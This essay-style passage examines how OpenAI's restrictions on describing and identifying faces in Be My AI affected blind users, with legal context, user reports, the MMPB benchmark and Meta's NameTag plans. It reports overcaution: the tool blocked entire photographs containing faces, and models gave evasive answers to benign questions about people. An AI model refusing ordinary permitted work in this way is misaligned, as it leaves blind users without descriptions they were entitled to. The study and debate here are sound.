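OpenAI had good reason to expect a lawsuit if it released a model that named people in photographs, though it might well have won. Apple has spent six years on its case without reaching a trial. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) gives a maximum of $32.5bn, which implies 6.5 million people at $5,000 each. Software that does not try to name anyone can also lead to litigation. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that the Seventh Circuit revived a case against an eyewear company whose website shows customers how glasses would look on them. The court wanted more evidence on whether BIPA's health care exemption applied. In July 2023 OpenAI also had to consider the per-scan rule, and it could not have known that the legislature would limit damages a year later.

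The law gave OpenAI much less reason to withhold descriptions of faces than to withhold identification. BIPA excludes physical descriptions, and Article 9 of the GDPR leaves room for a tool that describes people without identifying them, provided it handles traits such as race and health carefully. OpenAI seems to have agreed, since it later worked on separating description from identification.

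## What the restriction cost blind users

Blind testers of Be My AI lost descriptions of faces as well as names. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the tool between March and early August 2023. By September, according to OpenAI, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users, so OpenAI's decisions during the test would soon affect many more people.

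Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Be My Eyes also mentioned family photos, and wrote that blind people found it hard to check their own appearance without basic descriptions of faces. One tester thanked the company for descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died.

### How descriptions came and went

The tool was already blurring faces on 6 July 2023, twelve days before Hill's article. That day Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, demonstrated it in a speech to the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organization, by photographing its president, Mark Riccobono. In the printed version, *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (2024), the tool describes a man in a suit and tie near a podium. Buckley told the audience that it had blurred Riccobono's face, and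 asked how it could then explain the pictures of grandchildren on his holiday cards.

In comments under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a site for blind users of Apple products, two users reported on 8 September that the tool was describing faces. On the evening of 11 September, one of them found that it would no longer describe a portrait of his nephew holding a dog, although it had earlier described the nephew's smile. It could now detect only a placeholder with a notice about sensitive content. This was worse than the blurring because users also lost descriptions of the clothes, the dog and everything else in the picture.

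David Redmond, writing for the Irish sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, had the same problem, as did two of his colleagues. He described heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes, and thought the anger became a bit irrational after a certain point. One AppleVis user and their boyfriend, who are both blind, had been sending each other selfies and listening to the descriptions. The user compared the loss to somebody gouging out their eyes while they slept.

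In its statement, published on Monday 18 September, Be My Eyes called the lack of facial description "frustrating and disappointing" and warned that it might not be able to restore the descriptions fully in the short term. By Redmond's account, the company issued a seemingly unrelated update to its privacy policy the next morning, and the tool was describing faces again shortly afterwards. On that timeline, the outright block lasted about eight days. When Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working and referred him to the statement.

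In the system card it published on 25 September, OpenAI still presented facial description as unfinished work, writing that it was "designing mitigations and processes" to let Be My AI describe people without naming them. The text may have been out of date by then, or the fix of 19 September may have been provisional. Redmond suspected that the fix might not last, since even the developers couldn't promise that it would.

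### Description and identification

Be My Eyes wanted "basic facial and human descriptions" and said explicitly that it was not asking for identification, which raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve. OpenAI said it hoped to go further and someday let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do", while addressing concerns about privacy and bias. It also asked, but did not answer, whether visually impaired people should get special consideration in deciding whether a model should name a public figure or infer someone's gender, race or emotions.

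Allowing GPT-4V to name people in 2023 would have given the testers little of what they were asking for, because it recognized mainly public figures and was unlikely to recognize a tester's sister or colleague. The loss of descriptions was much more serious because it affected every photograph with a face in it.

OpenAI's refusal to compare faces may have hurt blind users more than its refusal to name people. GPT-4V might have been able to use a labeled photograph of a user's sister to find her in a new picture, but OpenAI had trained it to decline such requests.

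Users can sometimes work out who is in a picture from a good description. One AppleVis user, who had lost their sight fairly recently, used the tool on a family photograph taken the day before their wedding and could identify everyone because they remembered what their relatives looked like. After the wedding, the tool blocked the photographs, and the user felt shut out of the conversation about them. Someone blind from birth has no memories of how people look, though they may know that a friend has red hair and glasses.

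Redmond also reported that the tool had once given him someone's name without his asking. He concluded that it recognized faces, but he did not say whether the name was right or whether it could have come from text in the picture. OpenAI's refusal tests might not have caught this, because they measured how the model responded to requests for a name.

### The equal-access argument

Mosen's complaint that he should have the same information as a sighted person, and the similar complaint from Be My Eyes, rest on an argument that one can set out like this:

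1. Sighted people find out what others look like by looking at them, and they don't need permission.
2. A tool that could give blind people this information but withholds it leaves them worse off than sighted people in the same place.
3. Companies should not leave blind people at that disadvantage without a good reason.
4. So, unless there is a good reason not to, the tool should supply the information.

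A strong argument for describing faces to blind users is that a sighted passenger on a train can see that the person opposite has gray hair and is smiling, whether or not that person wants to be looked at.

Be My Eyes users could still call a volunteer, and Buckley said that more than 90% of those calls were successful. But he also said that some people do not want a stranger to see their messy kitchen, and others worry about taking a volunteer away from someone who needs the help more. The newly married user could have asked their sighted wife about the wedding photographs, but wrote that it was "not the same thing".

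The argument is weaker for identification, because sighted people cannot learn a stranger's name by looking. They recognize their friends, colleagues and some celebrities, so equal access would justify a tool that tells a blind user that a friend has walked in, and perhaps one that names a famous actor on television. A tool that named everyone on the train would give its user an ability that sighted passengers do not have. If OpenAI meant "just like sighted people do" literally, it was not proposing such a tool.

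### Consent and errors

Bystanders have not agreed to be photographed or described. A glance leaves no record, but the app sends a photograph to a company, and Illinois and European law can require the bystander's consent if the software processes the face in certain ways. But volunteers at Be My Eyes have always been able to see bystanders over video without asking them. A description of someone's hair does not seem to need more consent when it comes from software than when it comes from a volunteer, provided that the company does not keep the picture or compute a faceprint from it.

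Redmond compared the problem to taking a guide dog in a taxi. Society has long accepted that a blind passenger's right to travel with the dog overrides the driver's objection to the animal. He asked whether a blind person's right to an accurate description of a face might similarly override other people's objections to this technology analyzing their faces. He answered, "We don't know yet", since neither society nor the law had decided.

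The guide dog comparison shows that access for disabled people can outweigh someone else's objection, but I think it supports describing people better than it supports naming strangers. Unlike a taxi driver, a bystander hasn't chosen to serve the public. The dog also leaves at the end of the ride, while someone who learns a bystander's name can use it long afterwards.

Separately, testers complained that the model could get basic things wrong with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", and one said it had listed a dish that was not on the menu. Buckley's colleague Bryan Bashin received a description of his cane that wrongly included a red tip. Be My Eyes reported that errors became rarer and less severe during the test, but it still told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

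A wrong name is especially hard for a blind user to catch. The user may recognize a voice, but only if the other person speaks, and trusting a stranger because an app gave a friend's name could be dangerous. That risk is a good reason for an app to express uncertainty and offer a human check, but a weaker reason to withhold descriptions altogether, because a mistake about the color of a scarf rarely matters much.

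Descriptions of the user's own face carry a different risk. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* summarizes a BBC article by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used Be My Eyes as a mirror while applying skin-care products. The app's feedback was that her face might be closer to her culture's idea of beauty "if your jaw was less elongated". Costabel also interviewed a 20-year-old blind man who was choosing pictures for a dating profile. The model's descriptions of his hair color and expressions did not match his own understanding, and he said this kind of thing can make a person feel insecure.

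These are individual experiences, so they don't show how often such things happen, but they suggest that a tool can cause harm without identifying anyone. A model can be right or wrong about hair color, whereas the remark about Costabel's jaw was a judgment about beauty. Psychologists worry that such judgments could contribute to depression and anxiety, particularly in people who cannot check them. A developer could train a model to describe a jaw without rating it, though some users ask how they look. Redmond jokingly asked the tool whether he was "a fine specimen of a man", and it replied that he seemed well-presented.

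### Letting users supply the faces

One possible compromise is for the tool to recognize only people the user has already told it about. Timothy B. Lee proposed a legal version of this in Understanding AI in September 2023. His law would ban using face recognition to identify total strangers but let people use it to identify those they already know. He was thinking partly of Google Photos, which recognizes faces only within one user's library, and partly of blind people.

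A reader of Lee's article suggested a technical test of whether the user or the app "brings the dataset". If the user brings it, a blind person would save a few labeled photographs of each friend. The software would compare a new face with those photographs and either give a friend's name or report no match. It could still mistake a stranger for a friend, but it could not reveal the stranger's name. The reader also suggested limiting the number of people in the collection.

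One AppleVis user hoped to have the tool caption a whole photo gallery, ideally after training it to recognize individual people.

Microsoft's Seeing AI, the older app that Mosen had compared with the Virtual Volunteer, already let users save the faces of people they knew. In June 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would stop offering customers general access to software that inferred emotion, gender and age from faces, but it made an accessibility exception to keep using these capabilities in Seeing AI. The exception did not extend to naming strangers. A year later, OpenAI asked whether blind users should be given special consideration.

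The compromise has two weaknesses. First, the software has to analyze a stranger's face to determine that the stranger is not in the collection, so the consent problem remains. Second, users may be dangerous to people they know. Lee himself listed abusive partners among the people who would benefit from face search engines, and an abusive former partner will usually have plenty of photographs to put in a collection. An app could reduce this danger by requiring friends to add themselves from their own phones, though this would be less convenient.

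General chatbots have not been very good at this kind of recognition. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 111 people, animals, objects and fictional characters. In one version, the model received two photographs of a person under a placeholder name, then answered questions about a new picture, such as whether that person was in it. The questions also covered people's likes and dislikes. Human participants got 92.1% right on average.

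| Model | Score after a written description | Score after two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.5% | 66.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude sometimes avoided questions about people; GPT-4o, for example, answered "Unknown". Gemini did not, and was the only one of the three that did about as well with photographs as with text. The scores include questions about animals and objects, so refusals may not explain the whole gap between photographs and text. The researchers counted as many as 2,237 evasive answers to 7,501 questions about people, or about 30%, but this was the maximum across models, and they did not attribute it to GPT-4o.

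Kim and colleagues also printed GPT-4o's explanation of its behavior, which cited safety rules and European law. A model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what caused its answer, so this is not evidence of why GPT-4o responded as it did. The evasive answers were concentrated in questions about people, which is much better evidence that safety training was involved. Even so, most of the people in the test were characters in film portraits, and a model might treat an actor differently from a user's friend.

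Besides refusals, limited accuracy would be an obstacle to using a chatbot this way. Six openly available models averaged 71.5% on recognition questions after one reference picture and only 73.3% after five. Their accuracy fell as the researchers gave them written descriptions of more people or things at once, up to 50. For a blind user with fifty friends, a dedicated face matcher would probably have worked better than these models.

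### Meta's NameTag

In 2026, reports about Meta's smart glasses raised the same questions about a product that millions of people already owned. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta was planning a feature to identify people and give the wearer information about them. According to an internal document from May 2025, Meta intended to release it first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the general public. Siegler's *I Am the Great Glassholio!* quotes the passage about this plan, by Hill and two colleagues, which adds that Meta did not carry out the conference release that year.

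There is good evidence that Meta planned to start with blind users, although both accounts depend on the same newspaper report. Meta also predicted in the document that civil society groups likely to attack the feature would "have their resources focused on other concerns". It may also have expected a launch for blind people to attract less criticism, but the published passages give no reason for the choice.

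More than 70 advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), asked Meta in April 2026 to scrap the feature. They warned that stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers silently.

On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions* reported that code for the feature, now spelled NameTag, was already in the glasses' companion app. Meta removed the code the next day. *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying the company had made "no final decision". The feature was never active for users, so nobody knows how well it would have served blind people.

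Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended the idea in July. He said the top request from the blind community was "who's in the room with me?" and that they were asking about people they knew and did not want a global database of faces (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Meta has an interest in this account, and Bosworth gave no survey figures, but the request is plausible and fits Lee's proposal.

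The design that reporters described fits Lee's idea less well. Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026) explains that the software would have compared faceprints with a database on the user's phone, but that Meta could update this database. The user therefore might not have chosen who was in it. Meta had earlier considered recognizing people whom the wearer knew through one of its platforms, which is close to Lee's idea. It had also considered recognizing anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram, which would include many strangers.

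Meta had also licensed face recognition software from another company for a prototype. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that the license supports up to 10 million face templates. A blind person who wants to know which friends are in the room might need a few hundred, though the license's maximum capacity does not show what Meta intended.

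Meanwhile, more blind people are getting Meta's glasses, which lack the feature. Be My Eyes now works with Meta to offer its services on them. In August 2026, Meta announced that it was donating 15,000 pairs to Vision Ireland (Moon, 2026, *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses to blind and visually impaired*). Redmond had written about the blocked faces for the same charity three years earlier.
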